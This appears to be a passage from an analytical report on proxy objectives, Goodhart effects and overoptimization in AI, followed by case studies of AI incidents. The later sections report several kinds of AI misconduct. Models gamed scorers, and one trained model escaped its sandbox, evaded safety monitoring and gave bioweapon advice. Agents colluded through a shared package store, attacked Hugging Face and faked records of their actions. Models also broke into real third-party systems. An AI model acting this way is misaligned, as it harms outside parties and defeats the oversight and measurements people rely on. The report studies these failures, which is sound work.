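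Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the objective contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else constant. Suppose the town starts with 1 million for clinics, 2 million for schools and 7 million for parks, which gives a value of 5.06. The first round evens out clinics and parks at 4 million each and raises the value to 5.41. The next might even out schools and parks at 3 million each and raise it to 5.46. Further rounds approach the best possible value of 5.48.

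But to find the most sensitive attributes, the human has to know the true utility function. A reviewer pointed out that someone who knew it could just give it to the robot. Neth similarly objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters, which this remedy requires them to do. He suggests a more modest strategy of stopping when things start getting worse, which in the town would be near the even split. This requires people to notice the decline, even if the effects come late or have several causes, and the system to let them switch it off.

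In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell doubts that designers will be able to specify objectives completely and correctly as AI enters more real-world uses. He therefore proposes machines that must pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. An optimizer unsure whether residents cared about parks would have a reason to ask before closing them. If designers could build such a machine, it wouldn't have the fixed, incomplete objective that the theorems assume.

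### What if the target is ordinary?

In the theorems, the robot maximizes its objective. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that Russell's claim is not obvious if the variables in the objective only need to reach plausible values. He imagines an AI that can make 10 widgets by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, or 10^60 by taking over the world and devoting the universe to widgets. If its objective is to make as many as possible, it scores highest by taking over, but if its objective is to make 15, an efficient factory is enough and the rest of the world can stay roughly as it is. The town's optimizer would also be fairly harmless if it stopped at a proxy score of 4. It would leave 2 million for parks, and the value to residents would be 5.41, close to the best possible.

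Armstrong then shows how the danger can return. Suppose the AI's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, so that making exactly 15 earns the top score of zero. Machines break and deliveries arrive late, so v varies. The expected score is

−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)².

An efficient factory that averages exactly 15 widgets makes the second term zero, but the AI can still gain by reducing the variance. It might build spare capacity, then take control of its suppliers, and eventually remove people who could interfere. Although 15 widgets is an ordinary output, making exactly that many with almost perfect reliability may require extreme values for all the other variables.

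This incentive exists but is much weaker than the one an unlimited objective creates. Suppose the factory's output has a standard deviation of 2, which gives an expected score of −4. Suppose a successful takeover would remove all variation, while a failed one would leave the AI with no widgets and a score of −225. The takeover is then worth attempting only if its chance of failure is below about 1.8 percent. An AI that wanted as many widgets as possible, and stood to gain 10^60 of them, would attempt it at almost any odds. The figures for the takeover are invented, but as with AIXI and its reward channel, the protection weakens as the system's chance of success grows.

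A forum post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, disputes Russell's claim, arguing that ignored variables are likely to take extreme values only if the system knows its environment perfectly. The post has a point, since a real system can't always undo its changes to the world and so has a reason to avoid irreversible ones that might later lower its score. A system that suspected that parks keep schoolchildren healthy might preserve the parks for that reason. But this caution protects only what might affect the objective. Once the system was confident that parks made no difference to clinics or schools, it would have no further reason to keep them.

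### The conditions for Russell's claim

All of this concerns objectives that leave something out. Neth counts this restriction as a limitation of the model, although he thinks such objectives are worth studying because people often can't measure everything they value. Theorem 1 also applies to proxies that merely correlate with the goal, because the proof requires the robot's objective to rise with the attributes it counts but doesn't require the human's utility to do so. A proxy can also include every attribute but weigh them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) illustrates how such a proxy may still reach its maximum where something people want is "completely sacrificed".

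For objectives that do leave variables out, Russell's claim holds under four conditions:

1. The system pushes its objective to an unusual value, or tries to meet an ordinary target with unusual reliability.
2. Changing an omitted variable helps the system do this, because the variable uses a shared resource or gets in the way.
3. The change continues to help until the variable reaches an extreme.
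4. The system can make the change before anyone revises its objective or stops it.

Pushing an omitted variable to an extreme is harmful if people care about that variable and no gain elsewhere makes up for the loss. It is a failure only if the loss is also grave and lasting. A more capable system can more easily find and carry out ways to sacrifice omitted variables for gains in its objective, but designers have at least some control over what the objective includes and how hard the system pursues it.

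## Does a small error in the objective become a large loss?

An objective can count everything that people value and still be slightly wrong. In the town that divides 10 million dollars among clinics, schools and parks, the value to residents is √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃, and an even split gives the highest value, 5.48. If the optimizer's objective overweights clinics by 10 percent, so that it maximizes 1.1√x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃, it spends 3.77 million on clinics and 3.12 million on each of the others, and the value to residents falls by about 0.1 percent. If it maximizes 1.1x₁ + x₂ + x₃ instead, a dollar always adds most to the objective when spent on clinics, so clinics get the whole budget and the value to residents falls to 3.16, a loss of 42 percent.

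Near the even split, these two objectives rank small changes to the budget almost identically, so a designer who tried only small changes could easily mistake one for the other. Their rankings differ more for larger changes, because only the square roots make each extra million count for less than the one before. The loss therefore depends on how big the error is, where it lies, and how far the optimizer goes.

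### Proxies that pass the test

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* models the problem as a test followed by deployment. Researchers train an agent and check that its values are close to human values. If it passes, they let it optimize the world with growing power. Each possible state of the world x has a human value f(x) and an agent's value g(x), and a number k measures the agent's optimizing power. An optimizer, in this model, is any rule that turns starting probabilities for the states into new ones and meets these conditions:

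- With k = 0, the probabilities stay as they were.
- The expected value of g never falls as k grows.
- As k grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states where g is at or near its maximum.

The Boltzmann optimizer, for example, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k·g(x)), where g(x) is the state's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With k = 10, if one state scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7.

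A proxy is *catastrophic* in this model if optimizing it eventually brings expected human value down to that of the worst state. The definition is strict because this has to happen with every optimizer and from every starting distribution that gives all states some chance. But the worst state in a model may be much less serious than the AI failures this report is about.

The paper's example is a railway junction where two trains approach and an agent controls two switches.

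| Setting of the switches | Human value | Agent's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three settings out of four, and it likes the crash best. Suppose it starts out crashing the trains once in 1,000 times and choosing the other settings equally often. The Boltzmann optimizer then gives these results:

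| Optimizing power k | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| 20 | 2.1% | 0.88 |
| 50 | 31% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 98.5% | 0.01 |

Optimization helps at first, as it did in the town when the objective ignored parks. Human value rises until k is about 17, because the optimizer mostly replaces unnecessary turns with the straight route.

Suppose a test meant to reject such an agent guarantees that f and g differ in at most a fraction β of the states, with all values between 0 and 1. Theorem 4.1 shows that a catastrophic proxy can pass if the test allows even one wrong state, provided that people regard no state as perfect (so f is always below 1) and do not value all states equally. As in the railway table, the proof uses a proxy that keeps the human value of every state except the worst, which it scores as 1. A junction with 20 switches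 has about a million settings, and the researchers would have to get every one of them right.

Theorem 4.2 is more hopeful. If people regard some states as perfect, and f takes at least three values, a catastrophic proxy must get every perfect state and at least one other state wrong. If 10 percent of the states are perfect, a test that allows errors in up to 10 percent of states will reject every catastrophic proxy. Some proxies that are not catastrophic by the strict definition could still pass the test and lower human value with some optimizers.

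The paper also considers a continuous world, in which n numbers between 0 and 1 describe each state and both value functions are continuous and range from 0 to 1. The agent passes if f and g differ by more than a tolerance α at a randomly sampled state with probability less than β. According to Theorem 5.1, a catastrophic proxy can pass however small α and β are. It stays within α of f except in a spike around the worst state, which is so narrow that a random sample lands in it with probability less than β.

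That spike has to be extremely steep. Suppose that neither function can change by more than 0.1 over a hundredth of the width of a one-dimensional world. A proxy that gives the worst state a score of 1 must then differ from f by more than 0.1 on at least 4.5 percent of the line. A test that samples the line evenly and tolerates errors that large on less than 4.5 percent of it will reject the proxy. Smoothness helps much less in a world with more dimensions. With ten, the same calculation guarantees disagreement on only about 3 parts in 10^14 of the space, which hardly any test would sample.

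Theorem 6.1 covers objectives like the town's, which rise with everything people value but trade those things off at the wrong rates. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. When the possible states are bounded, optimizing a proxy that omits nothing can bring human value down to a given level if and only if some efficient state is worth that much or less. In the town, the worst efficient choice is to spend everything on clinics, which is worth 3.16, so optimizing such a proxy can lower the value to 3.16 but no further. Leaving all the money unspent would be worth zero, but optimizing an objective that counts everything would never lead to that.

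### How likely is a bad proxy?

These theorems all prove that catastrophic proxies exist and can pass the test, but not that training tends to produce them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* states this limit and predicts that the most natural proxies that pass a strict test will be well aligned. An attacker who could choose the agent's values would need only one catastrophic proxy, but training does not select values for the harm they would cause.

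To get a probability, a forecaster would need to know how often training produces each possible proxy. The paper suggests assuming that training favors simple functions, for which there is some evidence. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and a forecaster can make the probability of a given proxy as large or as small as they like by choosing the language. The theorems alone therefore give no reason to prefer a probability of 1 percent to one of 50 percent.

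Suppose that a world has a million possible states, none with a human value above 0.9. An agent's objective scores all but 1,000 of them correctly, and those 1,000, chosen at random, each get a random score between 0 and 1. About 100 of them will score above 0.9, higher than any correctly scored state, so a full optimizer is almost certain to pick one of these errors. An error rate of 0.1 percent is therefore enough to make the objective useless. Because the errors are random, the result is a typical state rather than the worst one. A typical setting at the railway junction is worth 0.5, but a typical state of the world would be a disaster if most ways of arranging the world contain very little that people value.

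In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume something close to this. They study objectives that score only outcomes, and compare two baselines. In one, an agent follows a policy that contains no information about its environment or its designer's wishes, such as a robot with an untrained network that falls over and stays down. In the other, a highly capable agent knows its environment and maximizes an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes. They assume the capable agent does far worse, because it can rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two baselines.

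Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's wishes that an objective must contain if a full optimizer is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ D/a.

Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The outcome is the one for which this average chance is highest. D is the KL divergence between two coins. The first coin's probability of heads is the threshold. The second's is the capable agent's average result with an arbitrary goal, plus half the standard deviation of that result. If the threshold is 0.5 and the second coin's probability is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a billion, the objective then needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

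That would be a lot of information about someone's preferences, though a large laboratory could store it easily. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an agent that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the first choices turned out to be unattainable. Nobody has measured either quantity, so the theorem gives conditions under which a safe objective would be impractical but does not establish that real objectives meet them.

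It also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An agent that learned people dislike one blackout would learn nothing about whether they dislike another. Real training relies on generalizing from examples, and a second theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes so that values are equal within a group and independent between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be very large, but their argument assumes that outcomes in a group are equally attainable in each environment. The objective also has to stay fixed while the agent optimizes it fully. They acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then deploy a frozen system, which does not explicitly optimize its training objective.

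*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), by the same researchers, comes closer to a claim about likelihood because it describes an error that a common training method tends to make. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike it and want to be healthy. In the second case, a system that learns from her choices can easily mistake eating vegetables, which is her means to health, for an end in itself.

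Their example has a common state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1 percent of the time. From the intermediate state, the system can stay put or move to the goal, which returns it to the common state. Repeating this loop gives an average reward of about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned objective scores the intermediate state at +1 instead of −1, because people are pleased to see the system get there. Under this objective, staying in the intermediate state forever scores 1 per step, while the loop averages about 0.99. The optimizer therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. A tiny difference in score leads to opposite results, as it did for the optimizers that aimed away from 0.499 and 0.501.

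Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a small, fixed share of means into the objective has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. They also prove that learning from people's comparisons can produce the mixture. If people choose partly by what they expect to happen next, but the learning method assumes that they judge only the present, then with unlimited data on single steps the method learns how promising each state is instead of how good it is. In a 2018 experiment that they cite, an agent with a learned objective climbed a ladder in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and stayed on the top rung instead of fetching the key. That agent failed at its task but wasn't dangerous, and their theorem about severe misalignment covers only the three-state example.

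### When rare errors are enormous

We can also treat the error as a random quantity X, so that the proxy score is U = V + X, where V is the true value. If X has a *light tail*, like the bell curve, the chance of an error above a given size shrinks at least exponentially as that size increases, while if X has a *heavy tail*, the chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the true value V follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the error X. If X follows the same bell curve, the option with the highest proxy score out of a million has a true value of about 3.4, as in the earlier example of regressional error. Suppose instead that X exceeds any number t above 1 with probability 1/t². The highest proxy score out of a million will then be around 1,000, almost all of it error, and the true value of that option will average less than 0.01. Choosing the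 highest proxy score out of only ten options would give a higher true value on average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this pattern is general. They consider picking at random among options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises. If the error is independent of the true value and has a tail that shrinks faster than any exponential, the expected true value rises without limit, provided true value has no upper limit. If the error has a heavy tail and true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected true value returns to what it was before any selection.

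Heavy tails can also defeat a common safeguard. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. They usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, to keep the language model to answers that the reward model judges accurately. But with the heavy-tailed error above, the language model could raise its average proxy score by about 20 if just one answer in 100,000 were one that the reward model overrates by more than a million. The divergence would be only 0.00015, less than a thousandth of that caused by picking the better of two answers. The penalty would therefore have little effect, and the typical answer would be no better than before.

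Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic, but by their definition the system ends up no better than it started, which is far less severe than failure. Optimization makes things worse only if raising the error also lowers the true value, for example because both compete for the same resources. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that this can happen with some heavy-tailed errors. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that it is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since the error can grow in any direction that the objective leaves unconstrained, but they do not measure this. They also argue that nobody can determine the tails in advance, because nobody can write the true goal as a formula. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not prove that harm is the default.

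Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the tails of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched directly for strings with very high rewards. The best string they found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would require about 13 units of divergence, more than picking the best of 10,000 answers requires, and would raise the reward by less than 0.03. These results suggest light tails, but they concern two small models from 2023, and a light-tailed reward does not guarantee a light-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues also note that their favorable theorems assume independence, which seems not to hold in practice.

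### What the measured curves look like

The best-known measurement of overoptimization comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by three OpenAI researchers. Seeing true quality fall while a proxy rises requires knowing the true quality of a huge number of answers, and paying people to judge them would be very expensive. The researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90 percent of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

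The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves fit these formulas, where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy:

- Best-of-n selection: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

With best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, which is four times the divergence at the peak. With reinforcement learning, the score loses its whole gain at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the new results well.

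Larger proxies and more training data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimize more than one with 1.2 billion. This is mild evidence against the idea that a more capable system always exploits its objective harder, though the comparison involved only two sizes. Penalizing divergence worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at the same divergence.

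The researchers attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Regressional error with bell-curve noise would not make the gold score fall. They also warn against extrapolating, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately and a stronger system might not follow the same pattern. Their gold model may also differ from what people want, and the experiment would not measure any harm from that difference.

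*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues that found the same rise and fall when developers train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It also points out that the OpenAI researchers varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect. Such a law would help developers decide how much optimization a given set of data can support. The loss in all of these measurements is worse answers to prompts, so they are much stronger evidence that overoptimization is common than for any claim about AI failure.

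### Stopping short of the maximum

If a proxy is helpful at first and harmful later, the obvious remedy is to optimize it less. Marklund and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that this can work even when the objective contains very little information about what the designer wants. Under mild conditions, there is some objective and some limited amount of optimization that give a better expected result than a policy with no information. But this is another existence theorem, so a developer can't use it to decide where to stop. The OpenAI researchers could find the peak because they had the gold model, while a developer with only the proxy score would see it keep rising.

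Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* in 2016 as a way to limit optimization without finding the peak. It starts with a distribution of reasonably safe options, such as the actions a careful person might take, and ranks them by the objective. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the options' relative probabilities, instead of taking the best one. No option can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so if harmful options had a combined probability of p, that probability rises to at most p/q. This holds even if nobody knows which options are harmful or how well they score.

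For example, suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that one option in 10,000 is harmful and scores higher than all the others.

| Options the system picks from | Average score, in standard deviations | Chance of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 0 | 0.01% |
| Top 10% | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | 1% |
| Top 0.1% | 3.4 | 10% |
| Top 0.01% | 4.0 | 100% |

Each step down the table from the top 10 percent multiplies the risk by ten and adds less to the score than the one before. At the railway junction, where the starting crash rate is 1 in 1,000, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent would crash the trains 1 percent of the time and get an expected human value of 0.89, slightly better than the Boltzmann optimizer gets at any power.

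The guarantee depends on how good the starting distribution is, and it weakens when a harmful plan takes many steps. If the system picks from the top 10 percent separately at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions could become up to 10^10 times as likely as it was under the starting distribution.

A quantilizer limits good surprises as well as bad ones. A human had an estimated one in 10,000 chance of choosing AlphaGo's move 37, so a quantilizer that started from human play and picked from the top 1 percent of moves would have played it at most 1 percent of the time, however highly it scored. A developer who wanted the move more often would have to make q smaller, which would also raise the limit on the chance of harm.

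## What have AI systems done that their designers did not foresee?

An AI system's odd behavior supports the argument from optimization pressure only if the pursuit of a score explains it. The support is stronger if nobody foresaw the behavior, and stronger still if the behavior did serious harm. Recorded cases go back to the 1990s, but few meet all three conditions.

### Digital evolution

In digital evolution, a computer copies candidate designs with random changes and keeps those that score highest on a fitness function, which serves as the objective. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects firsthand accounts of experiments that surprised the researchers running them.

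In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move over land, scoring each by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion, but evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. In another experiment, researchers evolved repairs to faulty software and scored each candidate program by how closely its output matched the right answers, which they kept in text files. One candidate deleted the files, so the scoring code had nothing to compare and gave perfect scores to that program and all the others.

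Charles Ofria wanted to study digital organisms whose replication rate could not improve. He measured every mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent, but the rates eventually rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when those inputs appeared. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones. The organisms began sometimes skipping the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed the test and replicated faster afterwards.

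Nobody had foreseen these results, but the scoring explains each of them, and the researchers lost little more than time. Ofria's case is the most instructive because selection alone produced behavior that looks like deceit in organisms that had no awareness of being tested.

Other surprises were welcome. To prepare a six-legged robot for damage, a team used an evolutionary search to find the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team assumed the robot could not walk if its feet never touched the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. In another experiment, organisms following a trail of food could not sense where it ended, so the researchers expected the best solution to overshoot by one step. One organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end.

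Lehman and colleagues think that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected is probably the most common source of surprise in their field. This would give some support to the argument's third premise, that objectives and human values diverge in the states a search reaches. But they base this view on their experience, not on a count. They chose 32 stories from 90 submissions for a collection of "greatest hits", so the proportion of bad surprises in the collection can't be used to estimate how common bad surprises are in the field.

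### Cheating on tests

Developers now train language models on large numbers of automatically scored tasks, and some models learn *reward hacking*, which means scoring high on a training or test measure in a way its designers did not intend.

In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that it completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended almost entirely on how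 it scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR regards none of these estimates as a robust measurement. Counting every pass as a success would give an estimate at least 24 times as high as METR's usual method does. But discarding the suspect runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

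METR already had a definition of cheating and a rule for scoring it, so it had foreseen the general problem, if not the particular tricks. It counts conduct as cheating only if it improves performance on the test, so the score explains the behavior by definition. The cheating harmed nobody outside the test, but it damaged the measurement, which matters because people use such measurements to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. METR had to rely on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

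How often models cheat depends heavily on the model and the task. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared five models from 2024 and 2025 in four scenarios, most adapted from earlier tests by METR and Palisade Research. It found that OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often even when told not to, while Claude Opus 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models cheat especially often on tasks with no honest solution. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5 percent of impossible coding problems in one condition and 20 percent in another, the lowest rates of any model compared.

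A high cheating rate may also reflect the choice of denominator. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article, reports METR's finding that 16 percent of successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating. If a model attempts such a task 1,000 times, solves it honestly 84 times and passes by cheating 16 times, cheating accounts for 16 percent of its successes but only 1.6 percent of its runs. On tasks beyond a model's honest ability, most apparent successes may involve cheating even if the model rarely cheats.

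### Does cheating in training lead to anything worse?

Cheating on a coding test does not itself cause grave and lasting damage, but it would matter much more if models that learned to cheat in training went on to do worse things elsewhere. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of the company's Opus models on 80 tasks from its real training, called production environments, that they knew the model could cheat on.

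The model learned to cheat, and its behavior got worse well beyond the training tasks. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked both internal and third-party systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorized attack. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. To satisfy a grader, it gave advice on building biological weapons.

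When there was no clear grader, or no misaligned option that would earn a high reward, the model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task at hand. This is good evidence that the model misbehaved in pursuit of a score, because the harmful conduct depended on whether a score was available. The model's written reasoning also showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader.

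The comparison with the starting model can't, on its own, separate the effect of learning to cheat from the effect of long training on difficult tasks, because the two models differ by all of the large-scale training. A model trained for just as long on repaired versions of the 80 environments would be a better comparison.

Qi and colleagues set out to produce this kind of behavior, and developers had long worried about it, so it was hardly unforeseen. It also happened in simulations. They chose environments because they were hackable, and describe the result as a plausible proxy for a real training run without Anthropic's usual efforts against reward hacking. The result shows that such training can produce this kind of behavior, but not how often ordinary training does. They find it worrying that normal behavioral tests gave little sign that anything was wrong with the model.

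### The attack on Hugging Face

A real attack took place in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises in which an agent has to retrieve a secret string by exploiting one specified weakness in a target program. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the exercises cannot be solved in the intended way.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents with impossible exercises began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages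 and files there. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private database records and repositories. Most of the agents stopped running on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

The agents apparently wanted to learn how the benchmark would score them. METR used an AI model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' runs, and 21 in helping their peers. The primary motive was to understand or reach the scorer for about 60 percent of the agents, and to find solutions or other agents' runs for about 30 percent. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail and warns that the two main motives were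 often hard to tell apart.

The details of this case fit the theory imperfectly, though it looks like a textbook search for high scores. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to compute the secret string for any exercise. They had also read the benchmark's published paper and concluded from it that the scorer would inspect their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the string in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the string. The attack on Hugging Face couldn't have raised any agent's score beyond what it could already get. The agents attacked because they were mistaken about what the scorer checked, and a designer who had listed every high-scoring course of action would not have included this one.

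Some agents also ran experiments for the group that were almost certain to ruin their own exercise. An agent pursuing only its own score would not normally do this, although several of the volunteers had concluded that they could no longer pass. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain the behavior. The pursuit of a score therefore explains how the episode began better than it explains how it grew.

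OpenAI could reasonably have foreseen part of this incident, since most of its elements were already known and had not been prevented. Its models had been setting up unauthorized message boards during training since May. On June 26 an agent gained administrator access to the package store. The volume of agent activity then caused an outage on July 4, and OpenAI paused some evaluations while it investigated. It repaired the weakness, moved to a fresh copy of the store and approved new experiments on July 7. OpenAI had thus already seen agents take control of one of its own systems, but an attack by hundreds of them on another company went far beyond that, and its scale and target were surprises. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "absolutely wild".

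The agents knew that Hugging Face was off limits. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but METR found only one that declined to take part. A few considered alerting a human, but none tried to. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, the agent faked records of its actions. These fakes were all small tests of a method for fooling the scorer.

The agents did real harm by breaking into a company's systems and taking private data, but the damage was nowhere near grave and lasting enough to count as failure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything about the incident. METR's investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself carried out about 5 percent of the agent runs involved,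 to analyze it. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, which may have made the agents' conduct seem more innocent in METR's account than it was.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic has described four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises from one outside partner. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet.

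- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped when it realized that they were real.
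- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July Anthropic described the first three as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It later concluded that this was too generous. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model seems to have stopped its attack partly by luck, since it continued in most of the reruns.

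Anthropic writes that its testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. But its researchers had already seen milder versions of the same behavior, and they believe that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. So the company foresaw the tendency and had a standard precaution against it, but the precaution failed without anyone noticing.

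The role of optimization is less clear here. Anthropic identifies two faults, recklessness in pursuit of a task and biased reasoning that favored whatever let the model continue. One would expect recklessness from a model rewarded for finishing tasks. But when Anthropic looked for biased reasoning in its training runs, it found some instances and no increase as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. Qi and colleagues tentatively name reward hacking in training as a plausible risk factor behind recent security incidents, based on their deliberately corrupted model. Both findings could be correct if training strengthened the model's tendency to push on until a task was finished and the biased reasoning came from somewhere else, though nobody has shown this. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate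 the incidents independently.

### How often does it happen?

Anthropic's search is unusually valuable because it has a denominator. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts, singled out 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and found no incident as severe as the four it already knew of. Those four incidents comprised seven separate runs. An earlier scan had covered about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which Anthropic thought a model might have reached the internet, and it turned up three incidents, or six runs. Anthropic also built a simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident. These numbers give very different rates:

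| Where the behavior could have appeared | How often it did |
| --- | --- |
| All 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| 141,000 security tests with possible internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
| Simulated replication, Claude Mythos 5 | about 80% |
| Simulated replication, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | about 30% |

Critics of the argument could cite the first row, and proponents could cite the third. The figure in the first row is low largely because most of those transcripts gave the model neither a reason nor an opportunity to attack anyone. The figure in the third row is high because Anthropic designed the situation to elicit the behavior. The models in that situation did harm only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A forecaster needs to know how often future systems will meet situations like those in the third row, and scanning past transcripts cannot show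 this.

METR reported in August 2026 that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It gave this result a sentence or two in a post about something else, while news outlets around the world covered the Hugging Face attack.

### Which cases get recorded

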